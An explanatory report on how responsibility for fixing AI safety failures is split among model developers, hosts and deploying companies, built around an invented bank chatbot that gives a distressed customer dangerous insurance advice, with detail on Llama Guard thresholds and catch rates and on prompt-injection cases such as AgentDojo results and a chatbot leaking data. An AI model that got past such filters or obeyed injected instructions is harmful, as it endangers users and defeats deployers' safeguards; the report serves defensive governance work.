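# Who fixes a safety failure in an AI product: the model developer or the company that deploys the model

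## The companies involved and the places where a fix can be made

An AI product such as a customer-service chatbot usually consists of a large language model, which is a program trained on large amounts of text to generate replies, and the ordinary software around it. The company that runs the product often builds it on a model that another company trained, which it either rents access to or downloads. When a test reveals harmful behaviour, the right fix may be in the model, the surrounding software or the product's terms of use. Different companies control these, so they have to agree on who will make the fix before anyone can start on it.

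### From developer to user

The *model developer* trains the model and can change its weights, the numbers set by training that determine the model's replies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral are developers. A *host* is a cloud platform that serves other companies' models to customers, as Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft Foundry do. The *deployer* builds or runs a product on a model it did not train, and the user types into that product. Instead of using a host, a deployer can buy access directly from the developer or run an *open-weight model*, whose weights anyone may download, on its own machines.

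*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) describes a network of about 9,700 organisations, whose relationships were extracted from over 13,000 public documents. The usual word "chain" is too simple for this arrangement, because a firm may supply one company and buy from another, and data from users often flows back to improve the models upstream. OpenAI is a research laboratory, a supplier of models and the deployer of its own chatbot. Developer and deployer are therefore roles, and one company can hold different roles in different products. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that public documents omit private deals, which include the contracts where a developer and a deployer would write down who repairs what.

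Failures are also hard to trace through such a network. Hopkins and Klyman (2025) write in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that AI supply chains lack the modularity and redundancy that would let companies easily identify, isolate and correct a failure. A carmaker can trace a bad brake to its supplier and replace the part, which is harder to do with a bad sentence from a chatbot.

In an invented case, a bank runs a chat assistant on a developer's model, which it reaches through a host. A tester at the bank plays a customer who has fallen behind on her mortgage. The "customer" writes that she is worn out and that her family would be better off without her, then asks whether her life insurance would clear the debt. The assistant confirms that it would, advises her to leave the claim papers where her family can find them, and wishes her a good day. The reply may be accurate about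 the policy, but it is dangerous advice for this person. The tester writes up the exchange, and the bank now has a *finding*, a harmful behaviour that someone has shown and documented.

### Six places for a repair

The most far-reaching fix is to change the model's weights. The developer could do this by *fine-tuning* the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data for a particular use. Here, the data would be conversations in which a practical question follows a sign of despair, and the model would learn to respond to the despair first.

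The developer could instead leave the model unchanged and add a classifier, a separate program that reads the customer's message or the draft reply and labels it safe or unsafe. This kind of classifier is called a *guard model*, and Meta's Llama Guard is one example. If the label is "unsafe", the service would withhold the reply and show a helpline number. A host can run the same kind of filter on its own platform. Hosts also publish *shared responsibility models*, a type of document borrowed from cloud security that divides duties between a host and its customers, including which settings the customers manage.

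The bank writes the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's text. It could add an instruction not to discuss insurance if a customer mentions despair, and to offer a person to talk to, but the model may not follow it. A change to the product's design relies less on the model following instructions. The bank's software could pass any conversation about missed payments to a member of staff, or stop the assistant from handling insurance questions. *Responsibility follows control* (Buytaert, 2026) describes a parallel in programming tools, where a model can generate a database command, but whether the command runs depends on the permissions that people have set in the tool, the network and the database.

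The last place to make a fix is in the rules of use. The developer's usage policy could require deployers to keep a human on call wherever customers may be in financial trouble, and the bank's terms could tell customers not to bring personal crises to the assistant. But a person in the situation the tester invented is unlikely to read the terms first. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) notes that American software suppliers have in some settings shifted risk management onto end users, and that this can undermine it when the people responsible lack practical control.

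| Place | Who controls it | How fast it can change | Which other products the change reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The developer; with an open-weight model, also whoever downloads it | Slowly: new data, a training run, fresh tests of everything else the model does | Every product that moves to the new version, but no copy that someone has already downloaded |
| Developer's classifier | The developer | Faster than the weights: a smaller model to retrain, or a threshold to move | Products whose traffic passes through the classifier |
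| Host's filter | The host builds it; the deployer may choose its settings | A setting quickly; a new category of harm only after development work by the host | For a setting, one deployer's product; for the filter itself, products on the platform that use it |
| System prompt | The deployer | Minutes to write, longer to test | None |
| Product design | The deployer | From hours for a switched-off feature to months for a staffed handover | None, unless the deployer shares the design among its products |
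| Rules of use | The developer towards deployers; the deployer towards users | The text quickly; notice and enforcement slowly | Every product or customer that the contract covers |

The speeds in the table follow from the work that each change involves, and a particular company may be quicker or slower.

A *model-level mitigation* is a repair made in the weights through training. It stays with the model wherever the model is used, unless later training weakens it. Everything else in the table is a *system-level mitigation*, a repair made outside the model. Rules of use work on people, and the other system-level mitigations work on software. The developer's classifier is a system-level mitigation even though the same company runs both it and the model, because a bank that downloads the weights gets the effects of the safety training but does not automatically get the classifier.

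If the developer retrains the model, the change also protects customers of other banks, including banks that never tested for despair. But it also alters replies in an insurer's claims tool and in a novelist's writing aid, where a character's talk of death may not call for a helpline. The sentence the bank added to its system prompt doesn't affect those products, but it protects only that bank's customers.

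### Whether safety belongs to the model

In *AI safety is not a model property* (March 2024), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we should expect little safety from a model's weights. They start with phishing, the use of deceptive emails to steal passwords or money. A phishing email reads like any other email, with a deadline and a request to open an attachment. The malicious content is in the attachment or on the linked page, and the person who asks for the email need not show either to the model. A developer who wanted a model to refuse every phishing email would have to make it refuse to write emails. Better training does not help, because the model never receives the information that separates the harmful request from the harmless one. This makes the problem different from jailbreaks, the tricks by which users get around a model's safety training, which Narayanan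 and Kapoor consider potentially fixable.

They make the same argument about disinformation. Even if a model refused all requests for falsehoods, a propagandist could ask it to summarise true news stories and add the misleading frame afterwards. They cite research in which true but misleading information on social media increased vaccine hesitancy about fifty times as much as false information did. They conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, where attacks reach their targets. For phishing, that means email scanners and lists of blocked addresses. *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* makes the related criticism that some official risk frameworks concentrate on models and on technical tests that cannot address real-world harms on their own.

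The bank's finding fits this argument only in part. A healthy couple planning their estate may ask the same question about life insurance word for word, so the question alone doesn't show whether a customer is at risk. Had the customer kept her despair to herself, the only warning might have been three missed payments and a note in the branch's files, and no training could have made up for data that the bank never passed on. In the test, however, she expressed her despair in the chat, so the model had the warning. A bank can also supply missing context, which a phisher would hide on purpose. Narayanan and Kapoor limit their essay mostly to misuse and think that the argument applies less strongly to accidents, such as the one the bank found.

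Narayanan and Kapoor make exceptions, even within misuse, for output that is harmful whatever anyone does with it. Their examples are sexual images of children and memorised copyrighted text, and they say it is important to train models to refuse requests for the images. The essay once also listed intimate images of people who had not consented. They withdrew that example after a reader objected that a model cannot tell whether the person consented. They added that many developers still refuse all nudes and that this is a worthwhile trade-off, whereas refusing to write any email would be hard to justify. The correction arguably matters more than the original list, because it moves the dispute from whether context matters to how much legitimate use a refusal would prevent.

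Cullen (2024) argues in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, that some interventions make sense in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and that blanket statements against either do not help. Gardhouse and colleagues add an efficiency argument for making some fixes in the model. They consider changing the model a more reliable way to limit the output of prohibited content or sensitive training data than requiring every downstream developer to build overlapping safeguards.

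Help with weapons of mass destruction is the natural candidate for a fix by the model developer. Instructions for a nerve agent are as dangerous from a bank's assistant as from a homework tutor, and neither product loses anything if the model refuses to give them. One fix by the developer also replaces thousands by deployers, some of whom would never make theirs. Narayanan and Kapoor would object that most of a would-be bioterrorist's questions are about general biology, so a model certain to give no help would have to refuse all bioengineering questions. They also wrote that the information is readily available on the internet and that the hard part is the laboratory work. The objection about general questions still has force, but a claim from early 2024 cannot settle how much later models add to a search engine. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves proposed measuring the additional risk over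 existing models and tools, which has to be done again as models improve.

The disagreement is mainly about cost. Repairing the model is cheaper when the developer's expense, plus the value of the legitimate answers that other products lose, is less than the deployers would together spend on repairs of equal quality. The loss of legitimate answers is close to zero in the nerve agent case, enormous in the email case, and somewhere in between in the bank's case, which involves two different repairs. Having the model respond to despair before it discusses insurance would do little harm to other products. But a model that refused to discuss life insurance with anyone in debt would cause problems for much of the financial industry, so a bank that wants that restriction should put it in its own software.

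### Many hands

Suppose the bank had not tested, and a real customer had received the reply. In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described the difficulty of finding someone to answer for such an event as the "problem of many hands". She held that a person is to blame only if they caused the harm and their action was faulty. When many people build a system together, the event that visibly causes the harm is far removed from the decision that made it possible.

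*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer, Nissenbaum and colleagues, 2022) describes how many people contribute to a piece of software. Within a company, no one person makes all the decisions. Separate groups of engineers write separate modules and borrow others from outside. The finished program also depends on other programs and on hardware, which can be unreliable too. The paper applies the same analysis to models that one company trains and another adapts. Many people have already worked on such a model before it becomes a component in somebody else's system. The developer designs it for general use and the deployer puts it to a specific use, and harm can arise from the difference between the two. If the developer never specified what the model was suitable for, the developer may be partly to blame.

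In the bank's case, one team at the developer chose the training conversations, and another perhaps tested single questions but not long exchanges. The host shipped a filter with default settings. The bank's product team wrote a system prompt about mortgages and did not think of suicide. Each of these choices looks defensible by itself. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing a harm through several such choices as a technical challenge that people can meet.

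Knowledge, like causation, is spread across the companies involved. Gardhouse and colleagues observe that model developers generally have more expertise and money, while downstream companies better understand where and how people use the product. After the test, the bank has the finding but cannot change the model's weights, and the developer, which can change them, does not know about the finding.

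### Responsibility follows control

A popular answer to the problem of many hands is to hold each party responsible for what it controls. Buytaert, who founded the open-source publishing system Drupal, applies this principle to AI. A developer is responsible for how it trained the model and for the decision to release it, the company that builds the product is responsible for what the product is allowed to access and do, and a user who deliberately abuses it is responsible for the abuse. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) likewise argues that a company does not become responsible for layers it cannot control merely by owning the finished system. Dividing responsibility this way is fairer than putting the whole burden on one party, which would, as *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) objects, make that party liable for matters outside its knowledge and control.

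It works well where only one party could have acted. If the bank's assistant had read out another customer's balance because the bank gave it access to every account, the bank would be responsible because it controlled that access. Responsibility for the finding about the distressed customer is harder to assign. The reply might never have gone out if the developer had trained the model to notice despair, or if the bank had routed customers in arrears to its staff. Neither company can say that the outcome was beyond its control, and each can truthfully say that the other could have prevented it. Buytaert accepts this and says that several actors may bear responsibility for one incident. Expert opinion does not settle the question either. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, the median rating of general-purpose model developers was "highly"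 to "primarily" responsible on nearly all of 24 risks, but governments, regulators and standards bodies received equally high ratings on most of them.

When both the bank and the developer had control, choosing between them requires a further test, and the plausible tests give different answers. The bank can act faster, because it can change its system prompt the same afternoon, but a fix by the developer reaches more people. Lawyers and economists use the "least cost avoider" principle, which places liability on whoever could have avoided the harm most cheaply. Its answer depends on whether one counts the cost of protecting only this bank's customers or everybody's. Norhashim's *AI Governance Roundtable #1* records a discussion among industry, government and academia for the research programme AI Singapore. Participants noted that developers are often best placed to make systemic changes,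 and that banks have begun to negotiate specific terms with developers because they are directly liable for failures of their AI systems. The deployer there bears the liability and tries to recover what it can by contract. A bank may have enough bargaining power to do that, but the participants worried about deployers who have only a handful of developers to choose from and must take or leave the contract they are offered.

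Until someone decides which company should act, both have a respectable reason to wait. The bank can say it paid for a model with safety training, and the developer can say it expects deployers to test for their own use. If both act, they duplicate some work, but the customer has a second safeguard when one fails. If each counts on the other, the assistant keeps giving the same reply. Sharing responsibility after the event does little about this, because it establishes which companies a court should consider, not which engineering team should start. Buytaert says the harder question is what governments should require before any harm happens, and he would give every party duties over the part it controls. Even then, someone has to decide how much the developer must still do once the bank has connected the customer to a person.

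## Meta's Llama and Llama Guard: safeguards supplied, their use left to the deployer

Suppose the bank had built its assistant on Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, and ran it on its own machines. Messages between the customer and the model would not pass through Meta's systems. Meta offers free filters and publishes advice on using them, but the bank would decide whether to run them.

### What Meta builds in and what it hands over

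Meta releases Llama models in pretrained and fine-tuned forms. A pretrained model has only learned to predict the next word in a large body of text. A fine-tuned model has had further training for conversation, including Meta's safety training. Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* (2023) lists three methods used for Llama 2. Meta first trained the model on sample conversations that people had labelled for helpfulness and safety. Next, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, people ranked several answers to the same request, a second model learned to predict their rankings, and Meta trained Llama to give answers that the second model scored highly. Red teams also attacked the model deliberately, in repeated rounds, to find harmful behaviour. A deployer who picks the pretrained model gets none of this, and Meta advises them to do their own tuning.

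Meta offers three main tools that work outside the model. Llama Guard labels messages and replies as safe or unsafe. Prompt Guard looks for prompt injection, which is text placed in material that a model reads so that the model will follow it as an instruction. Code Shield looks for insecure code in the output of programming assistants. Meta's *Developer use guide resources* lists all three and says deployers "should deploy appropriate system level safeguards". Meta's *Llama Protections* recommends filtering everything that enters and leaves the model, and warns that no single guardrail prevents all risks.

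Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B*, the page from which deployers download the third version of the guard, reproduces the full Llama 3.1 licence. Under the licence, Meta supplies the model "as is" unless the law requires a warranty, and the deployer is "solely responsible for determining the appropriateness of using" it. The deployer must also cover Meta against third-party claims that arise from the deployer's use. If a customer's family sued Meta over the bank's assistant, Meta could therefore seek the money from the bank, to the extent that courts enforce the clause.

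The licence includes an acceptable use policy, which forbids uses related to suicide and self-harm, and the unlicensed practice of financial, legal or medical professions. The policy also obliges deployers to tell their users about any known dangers of the system, so the bank must warn its customers once it has its finding. Meta asks for reports of problems and gives four addresses for them, but it words this as a request and does not promise to repair anything.

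### How the guide for deployers changed

In its guide, Meta calls the companies that build on Llama "developers", although they are deployers in the sense used here. In the 2023 edition, Meta wrote that these companies would "play a critical role" in responsible deployment. It described the safety measures in its own products and added that companies using open models "will similarly need to ensure that their products are safe".

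Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* (April 2024), the edition for Llama 3, describes Llama as part of "a broader system that puts the developer in the driver seat". The earlier edition said that companies using open models need to ensure their products are safe, while this one says they "will have more power to ensure that their products are safe". The new wording presents the same work as a freedom rather than an obligation. Both editions also say, in identical words, that the companies "are responsible for assessing risks associated with that use case" and for applying best practices, so the change was more in tone than in the division of duties.

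The new wording had some basis, since Llama Guard did not exist when Meta wrote the first guide, and by April 2024 Meta was releasing Llama 3 together with Llama Guard 2. Meta said it left the settings to deployers because a model that refuses more harmful requests will also refuse more harmless ones, and the acceptable balance differs between products. Meta's example is a user who asks how a Ponzi scheme operates. A full answer may help a fraudster, but a refusal fails someone who wants to avoid being cheated. This is a good argument for giving deployers a choice about Ponzi schemes, but a much weaker one for making filters against the sexual exploitation of children optional, because no lawful product needs a different setting there. Once the weights are downloadable, however, Meta has no technical means of making any filter compulsory.

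Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* (2024), reissued in July for Llama 3.1, still left deployers in control of safety and gave them more duties. The new model could call outside tools such as web search, and Meta made deployers responsible for connecting it to the tools they chose. Meta had done its safety training for eight languages. Deployers could fine-tune the model for other languages, but were then responsible for making that use safe.

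With Llama 4 in 2025, Meta dropped the word "Responsible" from the title of its guide for developers. The *Developer Use Guide* adds advice on agents, systems in which a model acts through software tools. Meta describes the guide as a collection of best practices and "recommends" following it for safe deployment.

### How Llama Guard labels a conversation

Llama Guard is itself a language model, which Meta fine-tuned to write a verdict where a chatbot would write a reply. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, describe the first version, and the later ones work in the same way:

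1. The deployer's software writes a prompt for Llama Guard. It begins with the task, which is to judge either the user's message or the assistant's reply.
2. The prompt continues with a numbered list of hazards and a description of what counts as unsafe under each. Llama Guard 3 has 14 hazards, from violent crimes (S1) to the abuse of tools that run code (S14). Suicide and self-harm is S11.
3. The software pastes in the conversation, which may be one exchange or many.
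4. Llama Guard writes "safe", or it writes "unsafe" and, on a new line, the codes of the hazards it has recognised.
5. The deployer's software acts on the label, for example by withholding the reply.

A deployer can also use a finer measure than the written label. Before a language model writes a word, it calculates a probability for each word that could come next. The probability that the first word will be "unsafe" serves as a score between 0 and 1, and the deployer chooses the threshold above which a message counts as unsafe. If the bank's reply about life insurance scores 0.35, the customer receives it at a threshold of 0.5, but the software blocks it at 0.3. The lower threshold catches more harmful replies but also blocks more harmless ones.

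The descriptions in the hazard list matter as much as the threshold. In 2023, Inan and colleagues held that if a person expressed or implied an intent to harm themselves, any answer that didn't link to health resources was inappropriate, however supportive it was. The bank's reply plainly fails that test. For Llama Guard 3, Meta defined the hazard as responses that "enable, encourage, or endorse" self-harm. Advice to leave the claim papers where the family can find them might count as enabling it, but a reader could also see the advice as just a correct answer about a policy.

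The bank would have a different problem with hazard S6, "specialized advice", which covers financial, medical and legal advice together. Leaving S6 on the list may block much of the financial advice a mortgage assistant is meant to give, but deleting it would also remove the check on medical advice. The sensible course is to rewrite the category's description, which a deployer can do without retraining the guard.

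Inan and colleagues trained the model to handle such edits. They took conversations that violated a hazard, deleted that hazard from the list in the prompt, and changed the correct answer to "safe". This taught the model to judge conversations by the list it was given. A deployer can also add two to four sample conversations for each hazard to the prompt, or fine-tune the guard on its own data.

### Results from Meta's own tests

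To train the first version of Llama Guard, Inan and colleagues took opening messages from a public Anthropic dataset in which people had tried to provoke harmful replies. A Llama model wrote new responses, some cooperative and some refusing, and Meta's red team labelled 13,997 pairs of message and response. The researchers trained on three quarters of the pairs and tested on the rest.

Meta's team measured Llama Guard's performance by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged items that are unsafe, recall is the share of unsafe items that are flagged, and the area summarises both over all thresholds, with 1 as a perfect score. On responses in Meta's test set, Llama Guard scored 0.953, against 0.769 for OpenAI's moderation service and 0.699 for Google's Perspective. But Meta's team had labelled this test set by the same rules it taught Llama Guard, while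 the competitors followed their own rules. On OpenAI's dataset, Llama Guard scored 0.847, slightly below OpenAI's 0.856. On ToxicChat, a set of real conversations that none of the tools had trained on, Llama Guard scored higher than OpenAI's service, but the scores were only 0.626 and 0.588.

Self-harm was also the rarest hazard in the data, accounting for only 96 of the 13,997 responses, so the test set held about two dozen examples. That makes the high self-harm score, 0.943, weak evidence for a product whose main risk is that customers will harm themselves.

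Llama Guard 4 followed in April 2025. It has 12 billion parameters, handles images as well as text, and is based on one of the Llama 4 models. According to Meta's figures in NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview*, it flags 69% of unsafe English replies and wrongly flags 11% of safe ones. Across seven other languages, those rates are 43% and 3%.

These numbers look much worse than those Meta reported for the previous version, Llama Guard 3, which flagged 93% of unsafe English replies and 4% of safe ones. The gap comes from a change in the test. Meta also ran Llama Guard 3 on the new test, and the reported differences between the two guards imply that the older one flagged about 65% of unsafe replies and 14% of safe ones. The new test weights every hazard equally, so a guard can't earn a high average by doing well only on the common hazards, and the test items may also be harder. A deployer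 who had planned around the 93% would have greatly overestimated the share of unsafe replies caught on the new test. Meta leaves out comparisons with competing guards because, it says, they follow different safety policies.

Deployers also have to choose where to put the guard. A filter on the customer's message can block a dangerous message before the model replies, while a filter on the reply lets the model try to answer it well. In some of Meta's internal tests, filtering messages prevented more violations but caused more refusals. Filtering only messages could be a mistake for the bank, because it might turn the customer away when she mentions despair, unless the software brings in a member of staff when her message is flagged.

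### The arithmetic of two layers

In an illustrative case, a model answers 500 of 10,000 harmful requests. If the deployer leaves out the guard, all 500 answers reach users. A guard that catches 90% of them lets 50 through. If it catches only half, because it fails on the same requests as the model, 250 get through.

The guard's published catch rate does not give *c*. Suppose a guard that reads requests catches 90% of the 10,000 and misses 1,000. All 500 of the model's failures could be among those 1,000, in which case the guard would add nothing. A deployer can find out only by running the model and the guard on the same requests and counting what gets past both.

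Llama Guard may share some weaknesses with the models it guards. It is derived from those same models, and Meta acknowledges that gaps in the original training data may limit its judgement. Both also have limited language coverage. Meta's safety training for Llama 3.1 covered eight languages and Llama Guard 3 supports eight, but neither covers Polish or Vietnamese, for example.

The second layer also flags some harmless requests by mistake. Suppose the same product also receives one million harmless requests. The table uses the 4% false alarm rate that Meta reported for Llama Guard 3 and both English figures for Llama Guard 4.

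| Guard on the replies | Harmful answers that reach users | Harmless replies stopped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 0 |
| Catches 90%, false alarms 4% | 50 | 40,000 |
| Catches 50%, false alarms 4% | 250 | 40,000 |
| Catches 69%, false alarms 11% | 155 | 110,000 |

Even in the best case with a guard, the software stops about 89 harmless replies for every harmful one. If a tenth of the affected customers phone the bank instead, its staff take 4,000 extra calls. The software would probably flag ordinary mortgage questions less often than the harmless items in a safety test, many of which resemble harmful ones. But it would still stop far more harmless replies than harmful ones, because harmless requests are so much more common.

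A false alarm does much more harm when it blocks a reply than when it only adds a helpline number below the reply, so a deployer could set a high threshold for blocking and a low one for the helpline.

### How many deployers use the safeguards

Meta does not see the traffic of models that run on other companies' machines, so it cannot count how many products use a guard. The nearest public figure is the download count on Hugging Face, the site that distributes the weights, which in June 2026 showed 61,673 downloads of Llama Guard 3 over a month. That figure is hard to convert into a number of products, because one company may download the file again for every server it starts, a researcher may download it for a single test, and a deployer who uses the guard through a hosting service is not counted.

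Hugging Face also listed five published fine-tuned versions of Llama Guard 3, compared with 1,801 of the pretrained Llama 3.1 model that Meta built it from. This is consistent with people putting far more effort into adapting models than into adapting the guard that is supposed to match them. The comparison is only suggestive, because companies keep many adaptations private and some will have edited the hazard list instead of fine-tuning the guard.

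Whether a company uses Meta's safeguards also depends on the software it starts with. Meta's sample software for Llama 3.1 came with a default safety configuration, which deployers could change. Companies that loaded the weights into other software had to add the safeguards themselves. Leaving them out saves money, since a guard is a second model to run on every message, and it avoids false alarms that annoy customers. Users cannot check which safeguards a product has. The Llama 3.1 licence requires a company that distributes a product containing the model to display "Built with Llama", but not to disclose the safeguards it runs.

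### Repairing a model that Meta has already released

If the bank reports its finding, Meta can train a better model and publish it, but it cannot replace the copies others already hold. Each deployer has to hear about the new version, test it with its own product and install it. Many will put this off because the new version may also change replies that used to work.

The 61,673 downloads of Llama Guard 3 illustrate the delay, because they came more than a year after Meta released its successor, Llama Guard 4. Some users may prefer the older guard because it is smaller and cheaper to run, and Meta names it in its list of resources.

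The Llama licence gives Meta only one power over existing copies, which is to end the licence of a deployer who breaks the terms. That deployer must then delete the model. A bank that has kept to the terms may go on using a model with a known flaw for as long as it likes. Meta could warn people who downloaded the weights from its page, because they had to share their contact details first. But the licence lets anyone pass on copies, so a warning might not reach everyone who has the model.

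The deployer is better placed than Meta to repair its own copy. A bank with its own copy of Llama can retrain it, at some risk of weakening the existing safety training, while a bank that rents access to a closed model must usually wait for the developer to change the weights. Changing Llama Guard is quicker. Without any training, the bank could restore the stricter 2023 description of self-harm, add its finding to the prompt as an example, and lower the threshold for that hazard.

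If this proves too weak, the bank can fine-tune the guard. Inan and colleagues found that Llama Guard needed only a fifth of the ToxicChat training data to match an ordinary Llama 2 model trained on all of it. The bank would still have to write or collect training conversations and check that the guard had not become worse at anything else.

Each of these repairs protects only one bank's customers. Others benefit only if the bank publishes its revised guard, or if Meta learns of the problem and corrects the next release. For Llama Guard, Meta invites reports of vulnerabilities and says it will "look to incorporate improvements in future versions". A finding can therefore lead to repairs in many places, but no one can require every deployer of the model to make a repair, or verify that they all have.

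### Muse Glimmer: a new licence and the same advice

Meta later turned to closed models. On 10 August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model that The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes as a partial return to the earlier approach. The model has about 30 billion parameters and runs on a personal computer without a network connection. Meta designed it for agents, which may read files and operate other software on the user's behalf.

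In *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, Meta strongly recommends against deploying the model on its own. It should be part of a system "with additional guardrails as required or appropriate" for the use. The download files include two compressed versions of the language model, a component for reading images and a small model that speeds up generation, but no guard model. For common uses such as chatbots, however, Meta evaluated Muse Glimmer with safeguards that filtered both requests and replies, so a deployer who installs only these files is running a different system from the one Meta tested.

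The filters remain available elsewhere. Meta's developer site lists Llama Protections and the guide for deployers in the same menu as Muse Glimmer. NVIDIA, which offers the model on a trial service, states more directly in *Muse Glimmer* (2026) that users are responsible for safe integration, "including implementing guardrails", before they deploy the model.

An agent needs this protection at least as much as a chatbot does. Meta reports that 28.4% of attacks on Muse Glimmer succeeded in a version of AgentDojo, which tests whether hidden instructions can hijack an agent. Google's Gemma 4, a model of similar size, did slightly better at 25.6%, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 did worse at 40.3%. Meta also assessed whether Muse Glimmer could help with chemical and biological weapons and rated the risk as moderate or lower.

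Meta released Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, instead of a Llama licence. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, the software developer Willison (2026) called this a step up from the "janky" Llama licences. Apache 2.0 gives users simpler terms and more freedom, but it has no list of forbidden uses, and its copyright licence is irrevocable. Meta therefore gave up the acceptable use policy, including its duty to warn users of known dangers, and the power to order a deletion. Those terms helped only where Meta could discover a violation, which is difficult when the model runs on somebody's laptop. The deployer's responsibility is unchanged, since Apache 2.0 contains almost the same sentence that made Llama's users solely responsible for judging whether a use is appropriate.

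Memory limits make the advice about guardrails harder to follow. The smaller version of Muse Glimmer needs about 17 gigabytes of memory, or 20 with image reading and faster generation, and Meta intends it for graphics cards with 24. That leaves 4 to 7 gigabytes, but Llama Guard 3 needs about 8 for its weights alone, even in the compressed version Meta supplies. A bank can put the guard on a second card or a separate server. A small firm with a single card would have to compress the guard further, find a smaller one, or run the agent without one.

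## Cloud platforms that host other companies' models

The bank in the original example rents its model through a host instead of downloading it. Its customers' messages pass through the host's computers, so the host can filter them, keep copies or cut off the service. But the bank now has two suppliers, the host and the model's developer, and a safeguard it expects from one may be the other's responsibility or the bank's own.

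### Filters and abuse detection

Microsoft, Google and Amazon all offer filters for the models on their platforms, but their default settings differed in 2025. Microsoft automatically filtered the OpenAI models it hosted for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and blocked anything it graded as medium severity or worse. Customers could change the threshold, but needed Microsoft's approval to turn the filters off. Google kept the adjustable filters on its newer Gemini models off by default, but always blocked child sexual abuse material. Amazon's filtering tool, Bedrock Guardrails, did nothing until a customer configured it and applied it to a model.

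A bank that kept every default setting would have had a self-harm filter on Microsoft's platform but not on Amazon's. Even Microsoft's filter might have let the reply about life insurance through, because each sentence in it is an ordinary remark about a policy. The bank would have to check which filters were running and then test them on the failure it had found.

Besides Guardrails, which protects the people who use a product, Amazon has abuse detection to find customers who break the rules. *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, a page from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes automated systems that may look for breaches of Amazon's terms or the model developer's. If they find one, AWS emails the address on the customer's account to ask how the customer is using the service. It may suspend a customer who does not answer or comply. If the systems detect images of child sexual abuse, AWS may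 block the request at once and report it to the authorities.

How much traffic AWS keeps for this purpose depends on the model. For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, it keeps traffic that a classifier has flagged, for up to 30 days. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, it keeps all traffic for up to 30 days, with an exception for some customers.

Abuse detection would probably have missed what the bank found, because neither the bank nor the customer was trying to misuse the model. AWS also makes its customers responsible for what they and their users enter and for what the model generates. The Llama licence has a similar term, but Amazon, unlike Meta, runs the computers that produce the reply.

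### The shared responsibility model

Cloud companies divided security duties with their customers long before they hosted language models. Under this arrangement, called shared responsibility, the division depends on how much the customer rents. A customer who rents a bare server must update its software and set its passwords, while the cloud company secures the building, hardware and network. A customer who rents a finished application mostly decides who gets an account and what data goes in. Amazon Bedrock falls between the two, since the customer rents a working model and builds the application.

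The model settles many disputes because it divides responsibility at a technical boundary. A customer is at fault if a thief reads its files because it left a folder open to the public, but the cloud company is at fault if the thief breaks through the barrier between customers' servers.

Microsoft has published a version of this shared responsibility model for AI. Amazon had not done so by May 2026, according to the *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards body OASIS. The framework is meant to work across suppliers. It divides an AI system into five layers: business and usage, information, application, platform, and model provider. It breaks each layer into components, and its main rule is that every component should have exactly one accountable party.

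CoSAI distinguishes eight roles. The model provider trains the model, tests its safety and discloses its weaknesses, and a data provider supplies data for training or use. A host fills two roles, running the infrastructure as platform provider and running the model and monitoring its output in the model-serving role. Another supplier may provide the software for building agents. On the deployer's side, an application developer builds the product, and whoever holds the governance role sets the rules and prepares for incidents. CoSAI expects users to follow the rules and report problems.

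For platform services such as Bedrock, CoSAI expects the host to supply "basic guardrails". The customer must evaluate the model before choosing it and design the application and its safety systems. A customer that runs an open-weight model on rented servers must supply all the guardrails itself.

### One leak and one bad reply

CoSAI's own worked example is a customer-service chatbot that reveals personal data from a connected database after a prompt injection. It assigns each party a different part of the problem:

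- The model developer answers for how easily the model follows injected instructions, and for documenting that weakness.
- The host answers for the isolation between customers that keeps the damage contained.
- The application developer answers for the input checks and access limits that should have kept the chatbot away from the data.
- The organisation that deployed the chatbot answers for having classified the data, decided what the chatbot could reach and prepared for an incident.

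This works well because at least one of the controls has a clearly correct setting. If the chatbot had no legitimate reason to read those records, someone should have denied it access, and an engineer can check whether they did.

The bank's finding is harder to classify because three of CoSAI's components seem to cover it, and the duties differ for each. In the table, the "accountable" party answers for the result and the "responsible" party does the work. The last two columns both refer to the bank because it built its own assistant.

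| Component | Model developer | Host | Application developer | Organisation using the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model safety and security systems | Accountable | Support | Support | Not involved |
| Application safety systems | Support | Support | Accountable | Responsible |
| Content filtering and moderation | Accountable | Support | Support | Responsible |

Both rows apply to this failure. The developer is responsible under the first because the model ignored a sign of despair, and the bank is responsible under the second because it let an assistant discuss insurance with customers in arrears. CoSAI would have each party fix its own layer.

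The third row makes the model developer accountable for filtering, which is odd when the bank uses Guardrails, because Amazon builds that filter and the bank configures it. The assignment makes more sense for a classifier that the developer runs itself.

The rule of one accountable party also weakens as agents become more independent. CoSAI grades agents from level 0, where a person carries out every action, to level 5, where people review the agent's work only afterwards. At levels 0 and 1, the user or organisation is accountable for what the agent does, and at levels 2 and 3, the application developer is. At levels 4 and 5, the application developer and the supplier of the agent software share accountability. CoSAI advises organisations with level 5 agents to define the supplier's accountability in a contract.

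CoSAI defines no penalty for a party that neglects its duties. It leaves liability and the duty to repair to contracts and the law, so the bank could use the table to negotiate with its suppliers but not to force a repair.

### Where the comparison with a server fails

A cloud company can specify in advance how a server should behave. For example, it can require that every request without a valid password fail, and a server that lets one through is faulty. No one can write a complete specification of this kind for a language model. A rule against the bank's reply about life insurance would have to cover every way a person can hint at despair.

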